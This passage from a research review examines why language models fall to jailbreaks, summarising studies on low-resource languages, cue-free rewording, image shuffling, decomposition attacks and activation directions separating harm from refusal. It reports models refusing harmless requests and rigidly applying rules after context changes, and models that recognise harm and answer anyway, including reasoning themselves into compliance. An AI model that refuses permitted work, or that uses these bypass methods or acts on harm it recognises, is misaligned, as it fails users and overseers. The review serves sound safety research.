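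Refusal doesn't carry over to every language, however. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested three open models on 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of the Yoruba prompts and Qwen2.5-7B with 74.9%. In Broomfield and colleagues' experiments, two Gemini models resisted every text request in Welsh or Tamil, while GPT-4o answered 24% of the Welsh requests, 8% of the Tamil ones and 10% of the English ones.

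The capability account is stronger for low-resource languages than for tense. Broomfield and colleagues found that models properly understood only about 45% of text instructions in Welsh and Tamil. A model that only partly understands a request may miss the harm in it, or give a muddled reply that a judge mistakes for compliance. High compliance in a low-resource language is therefore hard to interpret without separately measuring comprehension.

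### Several changes at once

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested combinations of wording changes on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI trained to reason about safety before answering. They wrote ten prompts for each of seven categories of harm and added up to three elements to them: an educational comparison, an expert role and a demand that the model assess its own answer. The comparison alone succeeded in one of the seven categories. Adding the self-assessment raised this to five, and adding the expert role as well made no difference.

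Shida and colleagues report these results as attack success rates of 14.3% and 71.4%. The percentages are shares of the seven categories, not of the 70 prompts, and the paper doesn't state how many prompts in a category had to succeed. Seven categories are also too few to rule out chance. Of the three additions, the researchers tested only the comparison by itself, so they can't show that the model withstands either of the other two individually.

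Shida and colleagues interpret the result as mismatched generalization, since the model may have learned to handle each addition but not the combination. The expert role and the educational frame change more than the wording, because they also give the request a respectable purpose. The demand for self-assessment is a better test of wording alone, because it doesn't tell the model who is asking or why. But Shida and colleagues also propose that this demand works by overloading the model's reasoning, which would be a failure of capability, and their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

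### Words that trigger refusal

Refusal can also depend on individual words. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two datasets widely used to test whether models refuse, rely heavily on "triggering cues". These are words with obviously bad connotations, such as "steal", and phrases that reveal a guilty purpose, such as "without getting caught". Few real attackers would write this way. The prompts are also repetitive. By one measure of similarity, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems.

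Golchin and Wetter then removed near-duplicate prompts, had GPT-5.1 rewrite the rest without the cues but with the same harmful aim, and gave both versions to ten models. The average success rate rose from 4% to 88% on AdvBench, from 11% to 79% on HarmBench, and from 4% to 88% on StrongREJECT, which they had not used to design the method. Some of the models were much newer than those in the past-tense study. On AdvBench, the rate rose from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Pro and from under 1% to 87% for GLM 5.1. A model judged whether the replies were safe, and it agreed with the majority of three human experts on 90 out of 100 replies.

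Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models had refused more because of the cues than because of the harmful aims. They suspect that developers' private training and test data have the same flaw, because a method based only on public datasets worked on every developer's models. If so, a model could have scored well throughout its training by reacting to the cues.

However, the rewriting both replaced the cues and moved each request into a fictional setting such as a video game, so the results don't separate the effect of the missing words from the effect of the fiction. The judge also had an advantage over the models it was judging, because it received a description of the original harmful aim. It is easy to see the fraud in a game scenario if you know the scenario began as a request about fraud, but a model that receives only the scenario has to guess whether the aim is harmful, and a game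 designer might innocently send something similar.

Wording cues may affect whether a model recognizes malicious intent, as well as whether it refuses. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that previously near-perfect probes for malicious intent failed once researchers removed the most telling words.

### Refusing harmless requests that sound harmful

Reliance on surface features also leads models to refuse harmless requests, as the experiment with fragments of harmful requests showed. An unusual format can trigger a refusal just as a suspicious phrase can. When Broomfield and colleagues put 90 harmless instructions into two of their unusual image formats, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of the resulting inputs. They suggest that ciphers are more common in safety training than in pretraining, so most of the model's training examples of ciphers are harmful requests. Yet Claude still answered 25%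 of harmful requests in one of these formats.

If a model often refuses harmless requests and also often answers harmful ones, its refusals are based on something that corresponds poorly to harm. Too much caution would produce mainly the first error, and too little mainly the second. Making a model more cautious trades one error for the other, as happened when Andriushchenko and Flammarion raised the share of refusals in training. In their study, Llama-3 8B refused 19% of the harmless requests while answering 27% of the harmful ones phrased in the past tense.

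This still doesn't explain why the model relies on such features. It may be able to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones but still refuse a harmless one because it resembles requests the model was trained to refuse. Or it may lack that ability, and vocabulary is the best signal it has. Over-refusal is evidence for the generalization account only in the first case.

### When a new wording really is more innocent

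The wording of a request is evidence about the person asking, so rewording it can change which response is appropriate. The experiments on tense and fiction assume that it doesn't. Suppose 40% of people who ask for instructions to do something dangerous mean harm, compared with 5% of those who ask how people did it in the past. A model that refuses whenever more than 20% of askers mean harm should refuse the direct requests and answer the historical ones. In an experiment like Andriushchenko and Flammarion's, its refusals would seem not to generalize, even though it applied the same rule to both groups.

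This defense of the models is limited, because instructions are equally dangerous whatever the tense of the question, and a model can discuss a weapon's history without explaining how to build one. The defense is also weak for formats that carry no information about purpose, since splitting a harmful request into four pictures provides no evidence that the user's purpose is harmless.

Researchers could test for this by rewriting harmless questions in every form they use, and by asking people who don't know the original request how dangerous the rewritten version looks. The same issue affects consistency training, which teaches a model to treat different versions of a request alike, because someone has to decide which versions are equivalent.

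### Why mild distortion works best

Disguising a request works only while the model can still read it. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?*, studied this limit in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They used three attacks that distort an image by varying amounts, for example by cutting it into blocks and shuffling them, to make it less like the training data. On GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and ByteDance's Doubao-1.6, mild distortion typically worked better than none or a lot.

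They explain this by splitting the success rate A into three factors, each of which depends on the strength s of the distortion:

A(s) = I(s) × [1 − r(s)] × q(s).

I is the probability that enough of the harmful intent survives for the model to detect it. r is the probability that the model refuses when it does, and q is the probability that a non-refusal gives the attacker what they wanted. The numbers below are invented.

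| Distortion | Intent survives (I) | Model refuses (r) | Reply is useful (q) | Attack succeeds (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Mild | 90% | 50% | 90% | 40.5% |
| Strong | 20% | 30% | 80% | 11.2% |

Mild distortion makes the model ten times as likely not to refuse (1 − r rises from 5% to 50%) and removes only a tenth of the intent. Strong distortion raises 1 − r only to 70% and removes most of the remaining intent. In general, more distortion helps the attacker as long as the proportional gain in 1 − r exceeds the combined proportional losses in I and q, so the success rate peaks where the gain and the losses are equal.

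GPT-5 behaved roughly this way. It refused 97.7% of harmful requests with intact images, 91.1% when the researchers split each image into four blocks and shuffled them, and 85.2% with 25 blocks. The average harmfulness score of its replies rose from 1.45 with intact images to 2.24 with four blocks, then fell to 1.73 with 25. That fall, despite fewer refusals, is what one would expect if the model understood the requests less well with 25 blocks than with four.

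Zhou and colleagues also compared four versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, on 168 requests. One version, which had stronger safety training, gave no harmful answers when the images were intact, and attacks on it succeeded most often when the images were shuffled in nine blocks. The standard versions already answered many of the requests with intact images, and shuffling mostly made attacks on them less successful, so distortion evidently helps an attacker only when the model would otherwise refuse.

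Zhou and colleagues suggest the same cause as Wei and colleagues, that refusal training uses narrower data, but say they haven't demonstrated it. Refusal might also be more fragile because it depends on finer distinctions. A shuffled picture could leave enough detail for a model to recognise that a question is about mixing chemicals, but not that the product is a poison. The model would then answer because it failed to recognise the harm, as the capability account predicts, and the success rate would still peak at mild distortion.

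Choosing between these explanations requires measuring recognition separately from refusal. Zhou and colleagues tried to do this by asking the models to label each request as harmful or harmless. With intact images, GPT-5 refused 97.7% of the requests but labelled only 5.6% harmful. With four shuffled blocks, it labelled 21.6% harmful, so by this measure distortion made the harm easier to recognise. The labels were evidently a poor measure of what GPT-5 had recognised.

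## Do models recognise the harmful intent in requests they answer?

The capability account can explain most jailbreaks only if models usually miss the harm in the requests they answer. Hussain and colleagues argue that they do, because language models match statistical patterns in text without grasping the situation behind it. They attribute this to the transformer, the network design that current language models share, so they don't expect larger models or added filters to fix it.

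### The case for contextual blindness

Hussain and colleagues describe four kinds of blindness:

- **Temporal degradation** is the loss of context over a long conversation. An attacker starts harmlessly and adds harmful elements gradually, and the model doesn't connect them with what came before.
- **Implicit semantic failure** is the inability to see past a respectable frame, such as an academic question or a piece of fiction.
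- **Integration failure** occurs when an attacker scatters the warning signs across text, images and earlier messages, so that no single part looks alarming.
- **Situational blindness** means missing the signs that a user is in crisis.

Attackers use all of these openings. Since refusal examples can't cover every disguise, Hussain and colleagues argue that a model must be able to infer a request's purpose.

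Their experiment covers much less than this list. Each of the six prompts was a single text message, so the experiment can't show what happens over 50 turns or across several images. They count moving from an emotional sentence to a factual question within one message as a test of temporal degradation, which stretches the term.

The researchers scored each test by whether the model disclosed the information. They ran six prompts on each of ten configurations and reported that the models disclosed the information in 54 of the 60 tests. The other six results all came from Claude Opus 4.1, which withheld the information for the same three prompts with and without extended reasoning.

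In the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 spent their reasoning on checking sources and comparing measurements, not on why a distressed person wanted the facts. This is surprising, since one would expect a model that thinks for longer to notice more. Reasoning can't have made a model more likely to answer, because every configuration except the two of Opus 4.1 answered everything. The researchers claim that reasoning made the answers more precise, but they didn't score precision, so the claim rests on their reading of the transcripts. For Gemini, they also compared two different models, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, so reasoning wasn't the only difference.

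### Is the limit architectural?

Claude Opus 4.1 seems to be a counterexample to the claim that transformers can't recognise intent. Hussain and colleagues reply that it has an "intent-aware architecture", which they infer from reasoning that considers the user's safety before the facts. But training can change what a model writes while reasoning without changing its architecture. The paper gives no evidence that Opus 4.1 differs in design from Claude Sonnet 4, which comes from the same company and answered all six prompts. Hussain and colleagues make a much weaker and more plausible claim in the appendix than in the body of the paper. There they describe the failures as "architectural choices rather than fundamental technical limitations", and say that developers can build in intent recognition if they make it a priority in design and training.

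Opus 4.1 wasn't consistently perceptive either. Hussain and colleagues ranked the prompts by severity, and Opus 4.1 withheld the facts for the first, second and fourth prompts but gave them for the third. The user in the third prompt says they feel hopeless, while the user in the fourth mentions a misfortune but no feelings. This pattern doesn't follow the researchers' own ranking, though they interpret it as a sophisticated assessment of risk.

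The larger problem is that the study never measured recognition separately. When GPT-5 gives a crisis line and then the facts, it may have missed the connection between the distress and the question, or seen it and judged that a crisis line was enough. Gemini's reasoning included a plan to provide supportive resources, so it had at least recognised the distress. The yes-or-no score does not distinguish between these cases.

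In *GrandGuard*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise and safely answer requests from older people for things that are riskier at their age, such as how to do a household repair alone in the dark. Some prompts, like those of Hussain and colleagues, combine despair with a question about a place. The researchers gave 500 prompts to ten models and counted a reply as safe only if it mentioned the risk and avoided enabling it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied safely to 89.8%, GPT-5.1 to 56.2% and GPT-4.1 mini to 22.6%. When the researchers asked the models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, most models flagged at least 60% as unsafe.

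Fan and colleagues subtract one rate from the other:

Δ = P(prompt flagged as unsafe) − P(reply is safe).

The gap (Δ) between the share of prompts a model flagged and the share it answered safely reached 50 points. The share of prompts that a model both flags and handles badly is at least Δ. If a model flags 90% of prompts and replies safely to 40%, then even if it flagged every prompt it answered safely, it also flagged and mishandled another 50%. Models with a 50-point gap therefore recognised the harmful intent in at least half of the prompts and still handled them badly.

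"Mishandled" here includes helpful replies whose only fault was omitting a warning. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe replies 43.8% of the time, but 30.2 percentage points of that total came from replies that failed only one of the two criteria. The result is evidence against the claim that models can't recognise contextual risk, but we can learn little from it about jailbreaks because these users weren't trying to get around anything.

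### Refusals when the model has stated the intent

*Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents RiskCueBench, a benchmark that uses the same prompts to test whether models recognise the intent of a request and whether they refuse it. It contains 120 high-risk intents, such as impersonating someone or getting into restricted data, and 40 controls. Each high-risk intent appears in four versions. The plain version states the aim in abstract terms, and the others add concrete context, an explicit risk warning, or both. The action, its object and its goal are the same in all four. The researchers gave 25 models the resulting 640 prompts, including the controls.

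Wang and colleagues gave each model every prompt twice. In one pass, the model had to state the request's action, object, goal, context and answer format. Graders scored this statement from 0 to 4, where 3 means the model got the action, object and goal right but might have missed something in the context or format. In the other pass, the model replied as an ordinary assistant. The researchers then compared the plain and more specific versions of each intent, using only the 2,335 of 3,000 pairs where the model had scored at least 3 on both.

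In those pairs, the more specific wording lowered the refusal rate by 17.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.8 to 30.8). The share of replies that helped with the risky aim rose by 10.7 points, though this result was statistically weaker. The explicit risk warning had no clear effect on refusals. The models could state the aim of both versions, so a failure to recognise it can't explain the drop in refusals.

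A stricter test complicates this. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 766 pairs with a perfect score of 4 on both versions, refusals fell by just 6.4 points, and the result was statistically inconclusive. A supporter of the capability account could argue that the effect nearly disappears once the model understands the request completely. The published figures allow a check on that argument, because they also imply the drop for the pairs in between:

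| Intent recovery | Pairs | Fall in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 on at least one version | 665 | 12.6 points |
| At least 3 on both, but not 4 on both | 1,569 | about 23 points |
| 4 on both versions | 766 | 6.4 points |

The drop is largest in the middle row, where the model identified the request's purpose but missed some detail. If poor understanding caused the drop, it should be largest in the top row. The groups contain different mixtures of models and intents, so we can't tell from the table why they differ.

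Both the intent scores and the safety labels are noisy. Three language models did the grading, and a further AI step resolved important disagreements. Wang and colleagues had people check 400 records, chosen to include many borderline cases. The final labels matched the human consensus on whether the model had recovered the intent in 87.1% of records and on whether it had refused in 77.3%. Agreement was lower on the exact recovery score, which the stricter test depends on (59.3%), and on a five-point safety score (40.4%). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 for recovery, 0.57 for refusal and 0.27 for the safety score. The 17.5-point result uses the more reliable recovery and refusal labels, but the refusal label is still noisy.

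Models also varied widely around the average. Refusals fell by about 70 points for Gemma 2 9B and 28 points for the Qwen family, but by only 6 points for DeepSeek and GLM models and hardly at all for OpenAI's open-weight models. A small drop isn't necessarily a sign of safety, because a model that rarely refuses either version would also show little change.

Wang and colleagues removed all operational detail from the prompts to make the benchmark safe to publish. A typical prompt asks the model to evaluate whether a certain kind of request is risky. An assistant could reasonably answer that, so some of the lost refusals may have been unnecessary. The benchmark also measures only whether the model recovers a request's intent, not whether it judges the request to be harmful.

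### Understood or not, refused or not

Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, applied a stricter test by asking models about the harm itself. They studied assistants like those in smart glasses, which see what the wearer sees and answer spoken questions. Each of their 2,902 test cases pairs a short first-person video with a harmful request. The harm may fall on the wearer, someone in view, a specific person elsewhere, or nobody in particular.

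The researchers collected each model's ordinary replies and also asked it what the user wanted to do and whether that could cause harm. If so, they asked it to specify who would be affected, how, and with what consequence. They counted a request as understood only if the model identified the action and scored at least 3 out of 5 for its account of the harm. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and its verdicts agreed well with those of human reviewers.

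Together, the two measurements give four outcomes. If the model understands the request, a refusal is called an "ideal guard" and an answer is called an "alignment gap". If it doesn't understand the request, a refusal is called a "reflexive refusal" and an answer is called a "comprehension gap". The table gives the percentage of requests in each group.

| Model | Comprehension gap | Alignment gap | Reflexive refusal | Ideal guard |
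|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open models** | | | | |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 43.9 | 23.5 | 15.8 | 16.8 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 41.7 | 35.6 | 7.2 | 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 62.6 | 24.0 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 43.6 | 33.0 | 9.5 | 13.9 |
| VITA-1.5 | 64.5 | 9.4 | 21.7 | 4.3 |
| Baichuan-Omni 1.5 | 53.4 | 12.8 | 26.7 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 36.7 | 17.7 | 15.6 | 30.0 |
| **Closed models** | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.1 | 35.6 | 7.2 | 35.1 |
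| Muse Spark 1.2 | 6.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 72.9 |

The two gap columns show the two products in the sum that separates failures to recognise harmful intent from failures that come after recognition. All seven open models failed to recognise the harmful intent in most of the harmful requests they answered. Both closed models recognised it in about 62% of the harmful requests they answered. In one case, Gemini correctly explained how secretly filming someone would violate their privacy, then helped the user do it.

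The capability account seems to hold for the open models and fail for the closed ones. Together, the models refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of the rest, which also seems to favour the account. But the open models answer most of the requests they understand, which limits how much they would improve by understanding more. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B answered 86.6% of the requests and refused only 23% of those it understood. If it understood every request and kept refusing at that rate, it would still answer 77%. If its understanding stayed the same but it refused every request it understood, it would answer 62.6%.

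By the same calculation, refusing every request a model already understands would lower the share it answers more than perfect understanding would. This holds for all nine models, although the two changes are nearly equal for Gemma 4 E4B. For Gemini 3 Flash, perfect understanding would lower the share of answered requests from 57.7% to about 50%, and refusing everything it already understands would lower it to 22.1%. The estimate for perfect understanding is rough because it assumes that a model would refuse newly understood requests at its current rate, and those requests may be subtler. Still, even when a model has a large comprehension gap, improving comprehension may not be the most effective fix.

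Models can also refuse requests they haven't understood. VITA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni 7B refused similar shares of the requests (26.0% and 23.4%), but Qwen had understood most of those it refused, while VITA had not. A benchmark that counts only refusals would rate the two about equally. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a safety audit of models that read both text and images, separates "blind" refusals for the same reason. It judges recognition from what the reply mentions, which avoids asking the model a leading question but can miss a hazard that the model noticed and didn't mention.

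The link between recognition and refusal also depends on the topic. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found that open-weight models identified the harm but gave guidance towards it anyway in 4% of cases about trafficking, 39% about labour abuses and 79% about surveillance. A general inability to act on recognition would have affected all three topics. The pattern looks more like refusal training that covered some topics much better than others, as the generalization account would suggest. However, developers may also have decided to allow more leeway on surveillance questions.

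### Where comprehension really fails

Some models in these experiments do lack the understanding needed to recognise harmful intent, mostly small open models working with speech, video or an unfamiliar language. VITA-1.5 identified the user's intended action in only 33.7% of the smart-glasses requests and Baichuan-Omni 1.5 in 47.7%. Both apparently often failed to understand the request at all, which is a more basic problem than missing its harm. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B fits the capability account much better, because it identified the action in 75.3% of cases but the harm in only 37.4%.

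A model can look safe because it understands a request too poorly to give a useful harmful answer, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with Base64. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined 200 replies in Chinese or Hindi from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. A judge had marked all 200 as non-harmful, but only 40% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

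Stronger models also have gaps, mainly in recognising harm to the user. Gemini 3 Flash understood 84.4% of the smart-glasses requests that threatened a bystander but 46.8% of those that threatened the wearer. For Muse Spark 1.2, the figures were 92.4% and 65.0%. Models most often judged requests that threatened the wearer to be entirely harmless. Han and colleagues suggest that models may treat a risk to oneself as a personal choice. If so, part of the gap comes from a disagreement about what counts as harm, and the models may still understand the danger.

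Like the labelling test by Timm and colleagues, the experiments that ask a model about harm draw its attention to the harm. Researchers can avoid this by examining the model's internal activations. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports 62 harmful prompts out of 200 for which a probe could detect the danger partway through the network, but the model still gave a harmful answer.

### When the facts change and the answer doesn't

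Models can also understand a situation and still be too cautious. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, gave 12 models 351 multiple-choice safety dilemmas, then repeated each dilemma with an update that made the previously safe action harmful. In one example from a smaller companion test, a background process on a file server looks like a routine archiving job, so the cautious choice is to leave it alone. The update reveals that the process is encrypting thousands of files, so the safe choice is to stop it.

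Choi and Kwon measured how often a model that had chosen correctly before the update stuck to its choice afterwards:

P(keeps the old answer after the update | chose it correctly before).

The average was 32.4%, ranging from 16.2% for Qwen3-32B to 77.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. On everyday reasoning questions that the researchers altered in the same way, the average was 15.1%, so the models were more rigid about safety than about everyday reasoning.

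To find out why, Choi and Kwon collected 121 written explanations of failures from 11 of the models. In ten models, every explanation took the update into account. Llama-3.1-8B did so in only 59% of its explanations, and its failures were often bare refusals, so it probably does have a comprehension problem. Across all 11 models, 76% of the explanations rejected a type of action whatever the situation. These models seem to have understood the change and applied a fixed rule anyway.

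"Understood" slightly overstates this result, because a language model judged only whether the explanations took the update into account, which doesn't show full understanding. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results are also harder to interpret, because 67% of its explanations addressed the update but dismissed it as fabricated or manipulative. Choi and Kwon consider this an over-reaction, but acknowledge that some suspicion is reasonable in a model trained to resist manipulation.

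The models here fail by sticking to a safety rule, which is the reverse of a jailbreak, but they show the same separation between understanding a situation and responding to it. Many jailbreaks consist of a false update, such as a claim that the user is a doctor or that the scene is fictional. A model that readily changes its answer when the context changes would therefore do better on this test but might be easier to deceive. Choi and Kwon didn't measure this trade-off.

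### Facts that the model has seen but must combine

Integration failure, as Hussain and colleagues use the term, is easiest to study in agents that operate a computer, because they collect facts from different screens. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 office tasks in which the instruction and each screen are harmless on their own but harmful in combination. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page gives the temperature of the hot tub, and another shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water that hot.

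None of these tasks is a jailbreak, because the user's aim is legitimate, but the design is unusually good at separating whether a model understands the danger from how it acts. Each task has a harmless version that differs by one fact, and other versions in which someone states the danger outright. The researchers counted harmful actions from server logs instead of asking a model to judge them.

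The general-purpose open-weight and flagship models took the harmful action in 70.9% to 91.6% of runs without extended reasoning, and in 17.5% to 51.9% with it. They completed at least 91.8% of the matching harmless tasks, so they could do the work and weren't just refusing it. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, the rate of harmful actions fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%.

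That drop doesn't necessarily mean that the agents had failed to put the facts together for themselves, because they flagged the problem when the researchers asked them about the same pages. The reasoning models also often wrote the conflict down before confirming the booking. One DeepSeek model did so in 81% to 87% of its harmful runs, and the other reasoning models the researchers checked did so in 50% to 69%. In the remaining harmful runs, the models may have failed to combine the facts.

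Reasoning made these agents safer, whereas Hussain and colleagues thought it made chatbots more dangerous. Both can be true, since reasoning can help a model find a conflict or do the task well. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that, after being trained to reason on harmless material, recognise that a request is harmful but then use their reasoning to justify answering it.

The best proprietary model in the test, GPT-6.1 Sol at a low reasoning setting, took the harmful action in 3.6% of runs and completed 83.6% of the harmless twins. This is further evidence against a fixed architectural limit. The other proprietary configurations also took few harmful actions, but three of the five completed no more than 65.5% of the harmless twins, so they avoided harm partly by completing fewer tasks overall.

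### When the information isn't there

Sometimes no reader, however capable, could recognise the harm in a request. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines a decomposition attack as one in which a user splits a harmful aim into a series of requests that achieve it together, though none could alone. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) adds the condition that a classifier seeing any one request alone should allow it. The paper considers attackers who spread the requests over accounts that the service can't connect, so no single account's history contains the whole series.

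If 1,000 people send the same innocent-looking question and 20 of them need the answer for a harmful project, a model that receives only the question must treat them all alike, apart from random variation. Answering helps the 20, and refusing turns away the other 980. More generally, if a share p of senders mean harm, any rule based on the message alone has an error rate of at least the smaller of p and 1 − p. Better comprehension or broader refusal training can't lower that minimum, so neither the capability account nor the generalization account explains the failure. The defender has to get more information or accept one of the two errors.

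Ambiguous requests are similar, except that a little context can resolve them. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested a small Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 24 requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose, such as getting into a locked phone. The model refused 62% of them without context, 33% when the user gave an innocent reason, such as owning the phone, and 71% when the user gave a harmful one. The harmful reason led to only two more refusals, while the innocent reason led to seven fewer. The model evidently uses context to some extent. But its refusal rate without context doesn't measure how well it recognises harmful intent, because the requests alone don't show what the user intends.

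To recognise harm, an agent may need facts that aren't in the text. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that whether an action such as deleting a file is harmful depends on what the user has authorised, which the model may have no way to know. A developer can supply that information through permissions, but can't train the model to guess it reliably.

To check whether an input contains enough information to reveal harm, researchers can give it to people and ask what they would do. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues did this with a sample of their tasks. Neither of two annotators would have carried out any of the harmful versions, and they completed all but one of the 72 harmless ones, so the pages contained enough information to tell the two apart. Hussain and colleagues report no such check, though their prompts would benefit from one. Someone who has just lost a job and asks for a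 quiet place with a view may be in danger, but most people who write that probably aren't.

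## What do a model's internal activations show about harm and refusal?

Researchers with a model's weights can record its activations while it handles a request, without asking it about harm. The activations should still represent a harmful request as harmful when the model answers it if jailbreak susceptibility is a failure of generalization, but not if it is a failure of capability.

### Finding a direction and testing it

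A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It processes them in layers, and after each layer it has a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand numbers long. This list is called the activation, and it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

To find a direction for harm, researchers choose a layer and a token position and record the activation h(x) for many harmful and harmless requests x. They average each group and subtract one average from the other:

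r = (mean of h(x) over harmful requests) − (mean of h(x) over harmless requests).

The result is an arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one. A new request's position along the arrow indicates how much it resembles the harmful group. Researchers often measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

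A probe learns its direction from labelled examples instead. The simplest kind computes

ŷ = sigmoid(w·h + b),

where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until ŷ is close to 1 for examples with one label and close to 0 for the rest. Researchers then test the probe on examples they held back, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples by accident.

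Both methods find only correlations. If every harmful request in the sample mentioned weapons and every harmless one mentioned cooking, the direction might track the topic rather than harm. Even if the activations contain information about harm, that information may not affect the model's reply.

Steering tests for cause by changing the activations partway through the computation and observing the reply. Let r̂ be the direction r scaled to length 1. Researchers can add the direction at a chosen strength α, or remove it and leave everything else in place:

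adding: h′ = h + α r̂  removing: h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂.

If the replies change, and an equally large random change doesn't have the same effect, the direction influences what the model does. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used both operations to check a refusal direction in two recent open models with 8 billion parameters.

### A single direction for refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that one direction in activation space controlled refusal in the chat models they studied. According to *Minionese* (2026), removing it stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

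Later work found a more complicated structure. *Minionese* also describes a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that could each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety or because a task is beyond the model. The directions differed, but steering with any of them had much the same effect on refusal and over-refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found that a direction for a compliant persona also affects whether two small models refuse.

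Some jailbreaks act on the refusal direction. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 10,000 adversarial suffixes per model, strings that an algorithm optimises to make a model comply. The suffixes that transferred tended to push activations away from the refusal direction, and requests whose activations were already less aligned with it were easier to jailbreak.

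These results don't establish whether the direction represents harm or refusal. A safety-trained model refuses most plainly harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so the difference between its average activations on the two groups mixes harm with refusal. If the direction represents harm, a jailbreak that suppresses it has kept the model from recognising the harm, as the capability account holds. If the direction represents only the decision to refuse, the model may have recognised the harm and answered anyway.

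### Separating harm from refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by studying a model's mistakes. Without using jailbreaks, they collected harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused.

Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. The chat format adds a few fixed tokens between the two to mark the end of the user's turn. The researchers had found that models refused fewer harmful requests without these tokens, which suggested that refusal forms there.

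At each position, the researchers located the cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and the cluster of harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes resembled.

| Request | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
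| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

At the end of the instruction, the model's activations cluster by whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, they cluster by whether the model will refuse. Harmful requests that the model answers still cluster with other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, as the generalization account predicts. Looking only at the end of the prompt would wrongly suggest that the model represents them as harmless.

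Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and compared it with the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, so they were nearly at right angles. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so this kind of steering could not establish which one represented harm.

The "reply inversion" test follows each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model is told to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so the correct answer is a word of agreement for a harmful request and a word that usually goes with refusal for a harmless one.

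| Request | Reply without steering | Change to the activations | Reply with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | No | Add refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Add refusal direction | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", as though the request had become harmful. If the direction merely made words of refusal more likely, the answer would have stayed at "No". The second row is weaker evidence, because a push toward "No" would leave that answer in place whether or not the model's judgment changed. The last row is more informative, because adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction had made the request seem more harmful,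 the answer should have stayed at "Certainly". The refusal direction seems to favor words of refusal even when they are the wrong answer to the question.

Zhao and colleagues then examined jailbreaks, using a request's closeness to each cluster as a measure of the model's "belief" about harm and refusal. Jailbreaks generally suppressed the refusal signal, but some left the harmfulness signal high.

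Zhao and colleagues also built a detector, Latent Guard, from the harmfulness signal and tested it on jailbreaks that had worked. Among successful persuasion attacks on Qwen2, Latent Guard classified 75% as harmful, while Llama Guard 3, a separate filter, caught 17.8%. By this measure, about three quarters of those attacks succeeded even though the model's activations represented the request as harmful. This is striking because a persuasive excuse might be expected to hide a request's purpose.

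Training can also remove refusal without removing the harmfulness signal, which barely changed when Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests.

The miniature model of Jain and colleagues had no concept of harm, so it could not show whether a model represents harm before it learns to refuse. *harmfulness directions in olmo* offers some evidence from a real language model, OLMo, whose developers published versions from many stages of training. When researchers steered the finished chat model with harmfulness directions from late in pretraining, the effect was modest. Directions from post-training versions were much more effective. Pretraining apparently supplies part of the representation, and post-training either strengthens it or ties it more closely to behavior.

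### Jailbreaks that weaken the signal of harm

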